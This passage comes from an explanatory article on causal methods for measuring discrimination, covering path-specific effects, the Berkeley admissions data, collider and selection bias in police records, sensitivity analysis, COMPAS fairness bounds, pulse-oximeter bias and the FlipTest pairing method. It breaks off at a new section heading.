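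If sex has a stronger effect on W, a woman needs an even better background to match a man on W, and the comparison makes discrimination against women look like favouritism towards them. The table varies A's coefficient in the equation for W, while the true disallowed effect stays at −1 in every row.

| A's coefficient in W | Match on nothing | Match on M1 | Match on W | Match on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
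| 0 | −2 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| −1 | −3 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | −4 | −2 | +0.5 | 0 |

Matching on M1 gives −1 in the middle row only by coincidence, because it measures the acceptable path A → W → Y, which has the same size there.

### Ways round the problem and their costs

If the equations are linear, the auditor can multiply coefficients. A regression of M1 on A gives a coefficient of −1 on A, a regression of Y on A, M1 and W gives a coefficient of 1 on M1, and the product is −1 in all three rows. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (Le, Tu and colleagues, 2026) shows that only the outcome equation has to be linear, as long as it has no interaction between the two mediators. The average outcome then depends only on the average of each mediator, so it doesn't matter which M1(0) goes with which M1(1). The construction firm violates this condition badly,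 because a career break lowers the chance of being hired by 60 percentage points for people who pass the test and doesn't change it for people who fail.

Another option is to replace the unknowable value with a random draw. To work out the effect through M1 → Y, the auditor lets each woman's test result depend on one career history and the firm's response depend on another, called a "recanting twin", which is drawn at random from either women or men. The average chance of being hired after a pass is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54 with women's career histories and 0.72 with men's. Women pass 44% of the time, so the effect is 0.44 × (0.54 − 0.72) = −0.079.

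This number comes entirely from the files, but it measures something different. It is more than twice the true effect in the first population and has the wrong sign in the second. The path effects also no longer add up to the total gap. In the example they sum to −0.299, while the gap is −0.288. A twin effect is still zero whenever the path affects nobody, and it has the right sign if the path affects everyone in the same direction.

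The twin effect is less reliable when effects differ in direction. Le and colleagues simulated 320 settings and found that the twin effect and the true effect had opposite signs in 5% to 43% of them, depending on the scenario. Disagreement became rarer as the correlation between M1(0) and M1(1) rose, but no one can estimate that correlation from data. For yes-or-no outcomes, they also derive limits on the difference between the two effects. An auditor can calculate these limits and should report them.

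*On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022) shows that an older method, which assigns mediator values by random draw, can produce an indirect effect when no individual has one. Suppose being a woman lowers the test result only of people without a career break, and the firm looks at the test only for people with one. Sex then affects nobody's hiring through the test. But if every woman receives a random woman's test result, some women with a break get the low results of women without one, and an indirect effect appears.

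Some researchers redefine the intervention. Díaz (2022), in *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding*, changes the information that passes along an arrow of the graph without changing the variable at the arrow's start. Gong and Zhu (2021), in *Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality*, send a new value of the attribute down one path and give the variables on that path a fresh set of background factors. Their effect can always be calculated, even with a recanting witness.

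Sending a woman's own sex down the path A → M1 → Y should change nothing, but with fresh background factors it lowers the women's hiring rate in the construction example from 32.4% to 23.8%. This happens because the firm now sees a career history unrelated to the woman's test result. That seems a serious defect if the claim is about what happened to particular applicants.

*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) divides the attribute into separable parts, such as the race entry on the lender's form. Its results agree closely with those from nested counterfactuals except when there is a recanting witness. The exception makes sense because the disallowed path A → M1 → Y and the acceptable path A → M1 → W → Y both begin with A → M1. However finely we divide A, the part that affects career breaks (M1) starts both paths.

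### Building a fair model

Nabi and Shpitser want to train models that have no disallowed effect. They fit a model by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make the data most probable, but only from those that keep the path-specific effect within set limits, usually at or near zero. The result describes a "fair world" as close as possible to the real one. In the simplest case, a linear regression with one mediator in which only the direct effect is disallowed, this means dropping A from the regression.

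Their method needs an effect that data can determine, so it fails when there is a recanting witness. In that case they suggest constraining a larger set of paths whose combined effect the data can determine. For the construction firm, this would mean also removing the effect along A → M1 → W → Y, which brings the total effect removed to −0.198. That is a safe choice if every path harms women, though it also removes something the firm was entitled to consider. In the second population, where the disallowed effect favours women, the total would have the wrong sign. Their other suggestion is to use upper and lower bounds on the disallowed effect. They reject a proposal by Zhang, Wu and Wu to delete arrows from the causal graph until the effect becomes measurable, calling it "redefining success". They are right, since deleting an arrow from the graph does not change the firm's behaviour.

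A new applicant's records come from the real, unfair world, so Nabi and Shpitser ignore some of them and average over the values the applicant might have had in the fair world. In the linear equations above, which have no covariates, the prediction would then depend only on the applicant's sex.

Chiappa and Gillam object that this discards information about individuals, and they correct the records instead. Suppose a woman has M1 = 0 and W = 0, and only A → W → Y is acceptable. Her sex lowered her M1 by 1, so its corrected value is 1. That reduction in M1 also lowered her W by 1, so W is corrected to 1 too. The separate reduction of 1 that sex caused directly in W stays. Her predicted Y rises from 0 to 2. A woman who started with a higher M1 would still have a higher M1 after the correction.

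The same correction would work with a recanting witness. If the route through both mediators were acceptable, the modeller would correct M1 and leave W alone, and her prediction would be 1. The assumption that sex lowers everyone's M1 by exactly 1 makes this possible, because it lets the modeller calculate M1(0), which no file contains.

Chiappa and Gillam warn that the result is probably unfair if the assumed equations are wrong, because the estimated background factors then absorb part of the effect of sex. They therefore add a penalty that pushes these estimates to be similar for both groups. They tested their method and Nabi and Shpitser's on census records with income as the outcome, treating the direct effect of sex and all effects through marital status as unfair. An unconstrained model was 82% accurate, compared with 72% for Nabi and Shpitser's method. Chiappa and Gillam's method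 reached about 80%, but with longer training it fell to 74%, no better than a dummy classifier.

### Testing someone else's model

Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, propose a test for a regulator who has to approve a bank's software. The regulator keeps an applicant's allowed variables at their actual values, changes the sensitive ones, and runs the software again. The software is fair only if the decision stays the same for every applicant. Equal probabilities are not enough, so the two loan officers Smith and Jones would fail. Checking every conceivable applicant could take an impractical amount of computing, but checking the real ones is easy.

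The test covers every path that avoids W, so in the funding example it targets the same effect as matching on department. It also avoids the recanting witness problem, because the software recalculates M1 for the same person while keeping W at its recorded value. But this only works if the software has an equation that calculates M1 from A. If the career break is only an input, changing the applicant's sex doesn't change it. The construction firm would then pass, since it treats men and women identically when they have the same career history and test result.

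Chockler and Halpern recognise this problem and also check for proxies. The disallowed inputs must not reveal much about the sensitive attribute, either alone or combined with the allowed ones. If half of the firm's applicants are women, they make up two-thirds of those with a career break, a shift of a third of a standard deviation. A strict regulator would reject a shift that large. But the check does not measure how much the input affects decisions, so a firm that recorded career breaks and gave them almost no weight would also fail. Nabi and Shpitser's approach estimates the size of the effect, but it cannot guarantee anything about a particular applicant.

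The regulator also has to know how the bank calculates its allowed variables. In one example, a bank is allowed to use salary and convert it to its own currency units, but during the conversion it replaces the last digit with 0 for men and 1 for women. Keeping salary fixed would then, in effect, keep sex fixed too, and the software could discriminate freely.

Allowing a variable can even make a fair system unfair. Chockler and Halpern imagine software that approves a loan if the applicant has a high salary or low impulsivity. All men have high salaries and high impulsivity, and all women have low salaries and low impulsivity. Everyone gets a loan, so with no allowed variables the software is fair. If salary is allowed, the regulator must keep a woman's salary low while changing her sex. Her impulsivity becomes high, and the software refuses her. The effects of sex through salary and impulsivity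 had cancelled out, as they did for the executive's salaries, but holding salary fixed leaves only the effect through impulsivity.

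## What goes wrong when a cause of the decision is missing or badly measured?

Matching on the right mediators measures a direct or path-specific effect only if the records are accurate and include everything that affects both a mediator and the decision. Loan files, admissions records and police databases often contain errors and omit some of these factors. These problems can hide real discrimination, or make a decision-maker who treats everyone alike look biased.

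### Berkeley, department by department

In 1973, Berkeley admitted 44.3% of the men and 34.6% of the women among 12,763 applicants to 101 graduate departments. Because departments chose their own students, Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and J. W. O'Connell compared men and women within each department in their classic 1975 analysis. Few departments admitted significantly more or fewer women than expected, and about as many seemed to favour women as men. After pooling the departments and adjusting for how hard each was to enter, they found a small but statistically significant bias in favour of women. They cleared the admissions committees and attributed the overall gap to the upbringing and schooling that steered women towards crowded fields.

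The six largest departments show how this works.

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |

Overall, these departments admitted about 44.5% of the men and 30.3% of the women. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* (Freedman, Pisani and Purves, 1998) recalculates these rates as if men and women had each applied to the departments in the same proportions as all 4,526 applicants combined. The rates become 39% for men and 43% for women.

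As with the lender, the result depends on whether the analyst uses the women's or the men's mix of departments. Matching each woman with men who applied to the same department gives the men an admission rate of 30.3%, the same as the women's. Matching each man with women who applied to the same department gives women an advantage of 7 points, mostly because of department A, which received 31% of the men's applications and only 6% of the women's.

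None of these figures suggests that departments preferred men, but they don't include how strong the applicants were. Department A may have favoured women, or the 108 women who applied there may have been unusually strong. If they were strong enough, the department could have discriminated against them and still admitted them at a rate 20 points higher than men.

### Kruskal's objection

*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* recounts an exchange with Bickel, published in 1977, in which the statistician William Kruskal objected that comparing men and women within departments leads to the wrong conclusion if some other factor affects both the choice of department and the admission decision. In Pearl's retelling, that factor is the applicant's state of residence. A lecture slide on the UCLA website presents the general difficulty as the practical question of why to break the figures down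 by department and not by some other variable.

In an example with made-up numbers, department 1 prefers state residents, department 2 prefers non-residents, and both penalise women by 10 points.

| Admission rate | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Department 1, residents | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Department 1, non-residents | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Department 2, residents | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Department 2, non-residents | 0.6 | 0.5 |

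Half the women and half the men are residents. Three-quarters of the women but only a quarter of the men choose the department that prefers people with their residence status. So in department 1, 75% of the women and 25% of the men are residents. The department admits 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 45% of the women and 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 45% of the men. Department 2 also admits 45% of each.

An auditor who doesn't know where applicants live will find no difference between men's and women's admission rates, either within departments or overall. Yet every woman's chance of admission is 10 percentage points lower than that of a man with the same residence status in the same department. In the overall rates, the women's better choice of department exactly offsets this penalty.

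### A gap with no discrimination behind it

Hidden factors can also create a difference where there is no discrimination. Suppose half of each sex have strong references, which the university reads but does not record in its database. Both departments admit 80% of applicants with strong references and 40% of the rest, regardless of sex. Men choose department 1 with probability 0.8 if their references are strong and 0.2 if they aren't. Women choose it with probability 0.9 either way.

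| | Department 1 | Department 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Men with strong references | 80% | 20% |
| Women with strong references | 50% | 50% |
| Men admitted | 72% | 48% |
| Women admitted | 60% | 60% |
| Matched difference | −0.12 | +0.12 |

Of the women, 90% apply to department 1, so matching women to men in the same department gives 0.9 × (−0.12) + 0.1 × 0.12 = −0.096. This is an apparent penalty of nearly 10 points against women, even though the university ignores sex completely. The university admits 60% of each sex overall, so the raw comparison was right and matching on department introduced the error.

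Sex and references both affect the choice of department. A man's presence in department 1 is evidence that his references are strong, while a woman's presence there is no evidence either way. A variable with two causes, like department here, is called a collider, and comparing people with the same value of a collider can create an association between its causes.

The sign of the result depends on which department women choose. If they chose department 1 with probability 0.1 instead of 0.9, the same calculation would give +0.096, and the university would appear to favour women. Matching from the men's side gives zero, but only because half of the men apply to each department, so the two errors cancel.

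An auditor who obtained the references and matched on them as well would find no difference in either department. But recording more about applicants isn't always the remedy. In this example, the error became possible because the auditor matched on department, which could have been left out of the matching.

### Testing for discrimination when the hidden factor stays hidden

*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* offers a test that works even if hidden factors affect both department choice and admission. It uses inequalities that Pearl derived in 1995 for instrumental variables, which affect an outcome only by changing some intermediate cause. If departments ignore sex, sex is an instrumental variable, because it affects admission only through department choice.

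The reasoning takes a few steps. Suppose departments ignore sex, and consider whether department A would admit each person in the whole pool of applicants if they applied there. Every man who applies to A and gets in belongs to the share of people A would admit. Every woman who applies to A and is unsuccessful belongs to the share A would refuse. If sex has no hidden causes in common with the other variables, these two shares are the same for men and women, and they add up to 1. So

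P(applies to A and gets in | man) + P(applies to A and does not get in | woman) ≤ 1

The same limit must hold with the sexes swapped, and for every department. If a sum exceeds 1, departments must be responding to sex, because no hidden factor alone could produce it. Suppose 90% of each sex apply to one department, which admits 80% of its male applicants and 40% of its female ones. The share of men who apply there and are admitted, plus the share of women who apply there and are rejected, is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.26.

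The test has much less power when applicants are spread across departments. Among Berkeley's six largest departments, C attracted the largest combined share, with 12% of the men and 32% of the women. Even if C had admitted every man and refused every woman, its sum would be only 0.44, and the other departments' sums would be lower still. These data would therefore pass the test whatever the departments decided. The paper also proves that the inequalities are sharp when the attribute and decision each have two values, which means that some causal model without discrimination fits any data that satisfy them. Without assumptions about how strong the hidden factor is, the Berkeley data can't establish whether the departments discriminated.

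### When the record is a poor measure

A recorded variable can still be measured with error. Suppose an employer pays people exactly according to their skill, regardless of group. Skill has a variance of 1 within each group, with a mean of 1 in the advantaged group and 0 in the disadvantaged group. The auditor can't see skill, only a test result equal to skill plus random noise with a variance of 1.

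Take two people who both score 1. For the advantaged person this is the group average, so the best estimate of their skill is 1. For the disadvantaged person it is 1 above the group average. Half of the variation in test results is noise, so on average half of that distance is luck, and the best estimate of their skill is 0.5. The employer therefore pays the disadvantaged person 0.5 less on average. The same gap appears at every test result:

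(difference in mean skill) × (variance of noise) / (variance of skill + variance of noise) = 1 × 1/2 = 0.5

Matching has removed only half of the difference in skill, and the rest looks like discrimination. Averaging several independent tests shrinks this gap slowly, to 1/3 with two tests, 1/5 with four and 1/10 with nine.

Suppose a second employer sees only each person's test result and group, and pays them the best estimate of their skill based on the two. This employer pays a disadvantaged person with a score of 1 0.5, and an advantaged person with the same score 1. The gap is again 0.5, but this time it is discrimination, because the employer lowers people's pay based on their group's average. An auditor who looks only at average pay by test result can't distinguish the two employers, and has to find out whether the employer knew more about people's skill than the test showed.

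Noise in a measurement isn't a problem if the decision-maker relied on the same noisy record. If an employer sets pay strictly by test result, people with equal results get equal pay, and comparing them correctly shows no direct effect, however badly the test measures skill. An auditor should therefore match on what the decision-maker saw, even if a more accurate measure exists.

A related dispute from the 1970s, mentioned on the UCLA slide, was about a method called reverse regression. The question was whether a salary case should compare the pay of equally qualified men and women or the qualifications of equally paid men and women. Measurement error alone can make the two comparisons give opposite conclusions. Suppose an employer treats both groups alike, setting pay equal to skill plus luck, where luck has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to group. Among people with equal test results,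 disadvantaged employees earn 0.5 less, so they seem underpaid. But among people with equal pay, disadvantaged employees have test results that are 0.5 lower, so they seem overpaid.

### Who gets into the data

Sometimes the data leave out people entirely. Police records, the usual example, list the people officers stopped but not those they let pass. Loftus and colleagues point out that race and drug possession could be unrelated in the population but related among people the police have stopped. Being stopped is caused by both race and something unrecorded that drew the officer's attention, so it is a collider, like department choice. The auditor can't avoid matching on it, because everyone in the database was stopped.

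Suppose officers see 1,000 minority and 1,000 white civilians, and 100 people in each group are behaving in a seriously suspicious way. Officers stop all 200 of them, plus 300 minority civilians who are doing little or nothing suspicious. They use force in 40% of the serious stops of minority civilians, 30% of the serious stops of white civilians, and 5% of the minor stops.

| | Minority | White |
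|---|---|---|
| Civilians seen | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Civilians stopped | 400 | 100 |
| Uses of force | 55 | 30 |
| Force per stop | 13.75% | 30% |
| Force per civilian seen | 5.5% | 3% |

The officers discriminate both in whom they stop and in how they treat people in serious stops, yet in the database they use force less than half as often when they stop minority civilians as when they stop others. Needless stops of minority civilians rarely end in force, so they lower the rate.

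Dean Knox, Will Lowe and Jonathan Mummolo set out this problem in 2020. Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2021), in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, propose correcting the ratio of the two rates instead of the difference between them:

true risk ratio = risk ratio among stops × (odds that a stopped person is from the minority) / (odds that a person seen is from the minority)

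In the example, the ratio among stops is 13.75/30 = 0.46. The odds are 4 to 1 among people stopped and 1 to 1 among people seen, so the correction multiplies 0.46 by 4, which gives the true ratio, 5.5/3 = 1.83. The method assumes that officers use no force on people they don't stop, that the database contains every stop, and that race is unconfounded with the other variables, given the recorded circumstances.

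Estimating a ratio doesn't require knowing how often police stop people, but it does require knowing the racial mix of the people police see, and such data are very rare. For New York's stop-and-frisk records, Zhao and colleagues substituted a population survey and a national survey of contacts with the police, neither of which counts police sightings of civilians. They found that the uncorrected comparison may understate the effect of race on the risk of police violence by a factor of ten or more. The correction could be too large if officers patrol mainly minority neighbourhoods, because they would then see a higher share of minority civilians than the population survey suggests.

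Restricting the question to people already in custody doesn't remove the difficulty if race is assumed to have an effect from the moment police first see someone. Zhao and colleagues construct cases in which race raises both the chance of a stop and the chance of force after a stop, yet the average effect of race on force among people the police stopped is negative.

### Discrimination at one stage only

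Researchers have a better chance of answering a narrower question, such as whether one official discriminates. Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, consider a prosecutor who reads a police report and decides whether to charge the person arrested. They argue that researchers can measure discrimination in the charging decision even though the arrest may have been discriminatory and the database includes only people who were arrested.

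The argument depends on timing. The officer perceives the suspect's race before the arrest and the report, so race may have affected both. The prosecutor perceives it only afterward. One can therefore imagine changing only the race written in the file, just as an experimenter could change the entry on a loan form after the lender has settled the credit band. If the treatment is the prosecutor's perception, Stuart's rule against matching on anything the treatment has affected doesn't exclude the arrest or the report.

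The condition they need is called subset ignorability:

Y(z, 1) ⫫ Z | X, M = 1

M = 1 means the police arrested the person. Z is race as the prosecutor perceives it, X is the rest of the file, and Y(z, 1) is the charging decision the prosecutor would make after an arrest if they perceived the person's race as z. The symbol ⫫ means "is independent of". So if the prosecutor had perceived all arrested people with the same file as the same race, they would on average have charged the Black and white suspects among them equally often. This is exchangeability given the mediators, applied only to people in the database.

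If subset ignorability and overlap both hold, the matched difference, averaged over the files of everyone arrested, equals the effect of perceived race on charging. This is true even if the police lied in their reports, because the calculation measures only what the prosecutor did with those reports. Overlap would fail if the police arrested only Black people for some offence. Subset ignorability would fail if prosecutors also read witness statements that the researcher doesn't have and that were more common in one group's cases.

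Gaebler and colleagues simulated this with 10,000 datasets for each of 25 combinations of police and prosecutor bias. In the simulation, officers see white suspects dealing drugs more often than Black suspects, and their reports partly reflect this. Matching on both the report and the criminal record recovered the prosecutor's true bias, however biased the arrests were. Leaving out the report made the prosecutor look less biased, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 1% to 30% of the time. Their settings imply an error of only about 2 points, against a true effect of 20 to 40, but each dataset had 100,000 people, so the intervals were narrow enough for this small error to make most of them miss. A larger database reduces random error but not the error from leaving out the report.

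The condition is harder to apply when one person makes both decisions. In the policing example, an auditor who recorded how suspicious each person's behaviour was could compare serious stops only with other serious stops and find the 10-point difference in force. But this assumes that the officer's perception of race could be changed between the stop and the use of force, which Gaebler and colleagues accept is often hard to imagine. The comparison would also leave out the 300 needless stops, because there are no similar stops of white people to match them with.

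Even a successful measurement doesn't cover the stages before the decision. In the county that Gaebler and colleagues studied, prosecutors charged 748 of 1,637 drug possession cases, at nearly identical rates for Black and white suspects. But Black people made up 62% of those charged, far more than their share of the county's residents.

### How strong would a hidden factor have to be?

An auditor who can't rule out a hidden factor can work out how strong it would need to be to change the conclusion. This is sensitivity analysis. In the simplest case, a hidden factor has the same effect on the decision in every group, and the error in a matched difference is

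(effect of the factor on the decision) × (its share among disadvantaged people − its share among their matched partners)

With the references, this gives 0.4 × (0.5 − 0.8) = −0.12 in department 1, as before. The lender's matched difference from the disadvantaged side was −0.16. To account for all of it, the hidden factor would need one of these combinations:

| Effect on the chance of approval | Required difference in how common the factor is |
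|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20 points |
| 0.4 | 40 points |
| 0.2 | 80 points |
| Less than 0.16 | impossible |

The lender might say that its officers also considered whether applicants had a steady job. If a steady job raised the chance of approval by 40 percentage points, it would have to be 40 points less common among disadvantaged applicants than among advantaged ones in the same band to explain the gap. The lender can check this in its own files, which is a better basis for argument than the mere possibility that something was left out.

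Gaebler and colleagues ran a more elaborate version on real charging decisions, using felony arrests from a large American county between 2013 and 2019. Of these arrests, 25,918 involved a Black or non-Hispanic white suspect. Prosecutors charged 51% of the Black suspects and 50% of the white suspects. After adjusting for the alleged offences, criminal history, location, weapons and other details, the charging rate was 0.8 percentage points lower for Black suspects (95% interval from 1.8 points lower to 0.2 points higher). The rate was 2.5 points higher for men than for similar women (interval from 1.4 to 3.7).

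Their model lacked forensic evidence, among other things, so they used a method by Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett that describes a hidden factor by how much of the remaining variation it explains in charging and in race or sex. To judge which values are realistic, they calculated the same measures for variables they did have. A hidden factor as informative as criminal history would not change the sign of either estimate. One as informative as the alleged offences could change the sign of the race estimate and nearly change the sign of the sex estimate. In the most extreme comparison, a factor as informative as all the observed variables except the alleged offences could push the race estimate above 13 points.

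Gaebler and colleagues conclude that perceived race and sex had limited effects on charging. That is reasonable, but it depends on a judgement that prosecutors knew nothing else nearly as important as the charges themselves. The estimate is less than one point, so a change of sign would matter little, but the data can't exclude an effect of 13 points, which would matter more.

### Bounds on fairness measures

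An analyst can report the full range of values an effect could take given a hidden factor of limited strength, instead of asking what would overturn an estimate. Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023) do this for direct, indirect and spurious effects in *Causal Fairness Under Unobserved Confounding*. They first rewrite each effect, which involves two settings of the attribute, as a combination of quantities that each involve only one. Then they find the largest and smallest values each quantity can take.

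The limit on the hidden factor's strength is a number Γ, which is at least 1. With Γ = 1 there is no hidden factor, and the bounds shrink to a single value. If half of the people with given covariates belong to the disadvantaged group, Γ = 2 allows a hidden trait to be between two-thirds and four-thirds as common in that group as among all people with those covariates. Someone who knows the field has to choose Γ, or the analyst can report how large it must be before the bounds include zero. Schröder and colleagues also train prediction models to keep the worst case within the bounds small.

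The hidden factors in these bounds connect the protected attribute to the covariates, the mediators or the decision. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* notes that Kruskal's problem is different, because its hidden factor connects department choice to admission and does not affect whether an applicant is a man or a woman. These bounds would therefore not protect an auditor worried about references.

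*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) estimates a range for the fairness measure without assuming how strong the hidden common causes are. It first searches for causal graphs that fit the dependencies in the data, allowing for hidden common causes, and discards those that contradict background knowledge. If every recorded variable has a few possible values, a hidden factor needs only a limited number of states to reproduce any pattern in the data and any value of the fairness measure. For example, 2⁴ + 1 = 17 states are enough for a hidden factor that affects four yes-or-no variables. A sampling procedure then repeatedly draws hidden factors and equations that fit the data, and calculates the fairness measure for each draw. In a test on 50,000 simulated records, the middle 95% of draws contained the true direct, indirect and spurious effects.

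The real data concerned COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10, and the analysis counts anything above 5 as high. African-American defendants were 25.4 points more likely to get a high score than other defendants. These are some of the 95% intervals, in percentage points:

| Attribute | Effect | Interval |
|---|---|---|
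| Race | Spurious | 23.5 to 27.7 |
| Age (over 30 instead of under) | Direct | −23.5 to 0.1 |
| Sex (male instead of female) | Indirect | −5.8 to 17.4 |

The race interval is far narrower than the others, but much of its precision comes from the graph. The search produced a graph with no causal path from race to the score, so the direct and indirect effects are zero by assumption and the hidden factor has to account for the whole gap. If race affected how often the police arrested people, and so how many prior offences were on their record, part of the 25 points would be an indirect effect. Under the paper's graph, changing a person's race would not change their score, and the spurious effect compares different people, although the paper describes the interval as what would happen if a person's race had been different. The paper still argues that the effect is unfair, since COMPAS is an algorithm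 and nobody knows everything that links race to its output.

The wide intervals for age and sex seem to reflect more accurately what we can learn from the records. They aren't strict bounds, because each one leaves out 5% of the draws, and which models the procedure draws most often depends on its starting assumptions. Using the smallest and largest draws as the endpoints would come closer to a worst case, but the intervals would be even wider.

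### Pulse oximeters

In medicine, race can affect a decision through a measurement error. A pulse oximeter, which clips onto a finger and estimates the blood's oxygen saturation, tends to read too high for patients with dark skin. Some patients have a true saturation below 88%, as measured from a blood sample, while the device shows a reassuring number above 88%. Doctors may then give them too little oxygen or act too late.

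An auditor who matches Black and white patients on the device's reading will miss this. A Black patient and a white patient who both have a reading of 92% look the same to a doctor, who may treat them the same, although the Black patient probably has less oxygen in their blood. Matching on the blood sample would pair patients who are equally ill and reveal any difference in treatment that comes from the device. This is the opposite of the advice for the employer's test, because here the auditor wants to measure the effect of the faulty reading, and matching on a mediator removes the effect that passes through it.

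Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, estimated this effect on invasive ventilation, in which a machine breathes for the patient through a tube. They used two American databases of intensive care, eICU, with 37,222 admissions from hospitals across the country, and MIMIC-IV, with 4,897 from one hospital in Boston. In the notation used for the construction firm, W is the other measurements after admission, such as laboratory results and temperature, and V is the oxygen readings. With A = 1 for Black patients, the effect is the average of

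Y(1) − Y(1, W(1), V(0, W(1)))

Race changes only for the oxygen readings, while the rest of the patient's condition stays as it would be for a Black patient. W keeps the same value, so there is no recanting witness. The formula for the second term, like Chiappa and Gillam's, is a weighted average of outcomes for Black patients, with the weights for the oxygen readings taken from white patients who have the same other measurements. Zhang and colleagues estimated it by combining a model of the outcome with a model of the weights, so that small errors in one largely cancel if the other is accurate.

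| Effect through oxygen readings | eICU | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients ventilated (percentage points) | −0.21 | −0.46 |
| Duration of ventilation (hours) | +2.3 | +7.4 |

The oxygen readings made almost no difference to whether doctors ventilated Black patients, but those they ventilated stayed on the machine longer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that doctors may look at much more than oxygen when they decide to start ventilation. When Zhang and colleagues treated oxygen as the only mediator, the estimates became larger and in some cases changed direction.

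The 7.4-hour effect mixes the device's error with real differences in patients' oxygen levels, because V includes the true oxygen saturation from the blood sample as well as the device's reading and the discrepancy between them. The analysis also covers only patients who had a blood sample within five minutes of a reading. If doctors ordered blood samples more readily for some patients than for others, the data are a selected sample, like records of the people police chose to stop.

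Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the data could not determine the effect if W and V had a hidden common cause. Poor circulation could be one, since it can disturb both the laboratory results and the signal at the fingertip. Their 95% interval for the MIMIC-IV duration, 6.9 to 7.9 hours, accounts only for variation between samples of patients, and a hidden cause could move the estimate well outside it.

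## Can pairing people across groups by rank replace a causal model?

Kusner and colleagues use a causal model to work out what would have happened to someone had they belonged to the other group. Other researchers try to work this out from the data alone. They pair each person in one group with someone in the other, choosing the pairing that changes people's features least in total, and treat each person's partner as their counterfactual. This applies optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that dates to Gaspard Monge's 1781 study of the cheapest way to move a pile of earth.

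### Pairing on one feature

With a single feature, the cheapest pairing goes by rank. Suppose two disadvantaged applicants have credit scores of 600 and 640, two advantaged applicants have 650 and 690, and the cost of a pair is the square of the difference between its scores. Pairing 600 with 650 and 640 with 690 costs 50² + 50² = 5,000. Pairing 600 with 690 and 640 with 650 costs 90² + 10² = 8,200. Uncrossing two crossed pairs always lowers the cost, so the cheapest pairing keeps everyone in order. A person at the 30th percentile of one group gets a counterpart at the 30th percentile of the other. In symbols, a disadvantaged person with feature x gets the counterpart

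T(x) = F₀⁻¹(F₁(x))

where F₁(x) is the share of the disadvantaged group at or below x, and F₀⁻¹ finds the value that has the same share of the advantaged group at or below it.

A nearest-neighbour search would have matched both disadvantaged applicants to the person with 650. This method holds the score fixed, so it suits a question about the direct effect. Rank pairing lets the score change with the group, so it tries to estimate the total effect. For example, scores might follow a bell curve in each group, with a standard deviation of 100 and an average of 650 in the disadvantaged group and 700 in the other. A disadvantaged applicant with 640 would then be at the 46th percentile and be paired with someone who has 690. An additive model in which group membership shifts everyone's score by 50 points gives the same answer.

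When a feature has only a few values, pairing by rank may not give each person a single counterpart. Of 100 disadvantaged applicants to the lender, 40 are in the high credit band, compared with 70 of 100 advantaged ones. The pairing that changes the fewest bands matches 40 pairs within the high band and 30 within the low band, and pairs the other 30 low-band disadvantaged applicants with high-band counterparts. A low-band disadvantaged applicant therefore has an even chance of a counterpart in either band. If the lender approves everyone in the high band and nobody else, the pairing implies that race decided exactly half of the 60 refusals of disadvantaged applicants. The loan table alone showed only that race decided at least half. The pairing gives an exact figure because it assumes that being in the disadvantaged group never raised anyone's band.

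### FlipTest

*FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) uses this idea to test classifiers, which are models that give a yes-or-no answer. It pairs each woman with a man so that the total difference between paired records is as small as possible, then runs the classifier on both records. The flipset is the set of women whose result differs from their counterpart's. Its positive part contains women whom the model accepts and whose counterparts it rejects, and its negative part contains women whom the model rejects and whose counterparts it accepts.

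Because the pairing is one-to-one, the two parts are the same size if and only if the model accepts as many women as men. If a model hires 40 of 100 women and 55 of 100 men, the negative part is larger by 15 however the women and men are paired. The difference in size therefore measures only demographic parity, and the useful information is which women are in the flipset.

In one test, Black and colleagues used invented hiring data with two features, work experience and hair length, and a model trained to hire men and women at similar rates. The women in the positive part had much longer hair than those in the negative part. The model had equalised its hiring rates partly by rewarding long hair, which comparing the rates would not have revealed.

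The researchers also built a deliberately biased model to predict who was likely to be involved in a shooting, using only age and number of drug arrests from Chicago police data. The model rated 3,683 Black people as high risk, and 1,290 of them had white counterparts it rated as low risk. Of the 37,877 Black people it rated as low risk, only 4 had high-risk white counterparts. The 1,290 differed most from their counterparts in drug arrests, which was the bias the researchers had put in.

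Unlike matching, this kind of pairing always gives everyone a partner. In the segregated town, where the lender refuses every Black resident and approves every white one, the pairing with the smallest total difference between partners matches each Black resident to the white resident with the same income, whether the addresses are in kilometres or miles, and so finds all five refusals. But some partners may be poor matches. When Black and colleagues paired only people labelled as high risk in the data, there were 5,335 Black people and 629 white people, all of the latter quite young, so some older Black people got younger white counterparts. Because the model relies heavily on age, it rated those counterparts as riskier, which made race seem to help the older Black people.

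Pairing also adds noise. Black and colleagues found that the exact optimal pairing changed drastically from one sample to another, so they trained a neural network to approximate it. When they mapped one set of 10,000 points to another from the same distribution, 167 results flipped one way and 148 the other, although the two sets had no underlying difference. They present FlipTest as a starting point for an investigation and do not claim that a flipped result shows that sex or race caused the decision.

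### When the cheapest pairing is the causal one

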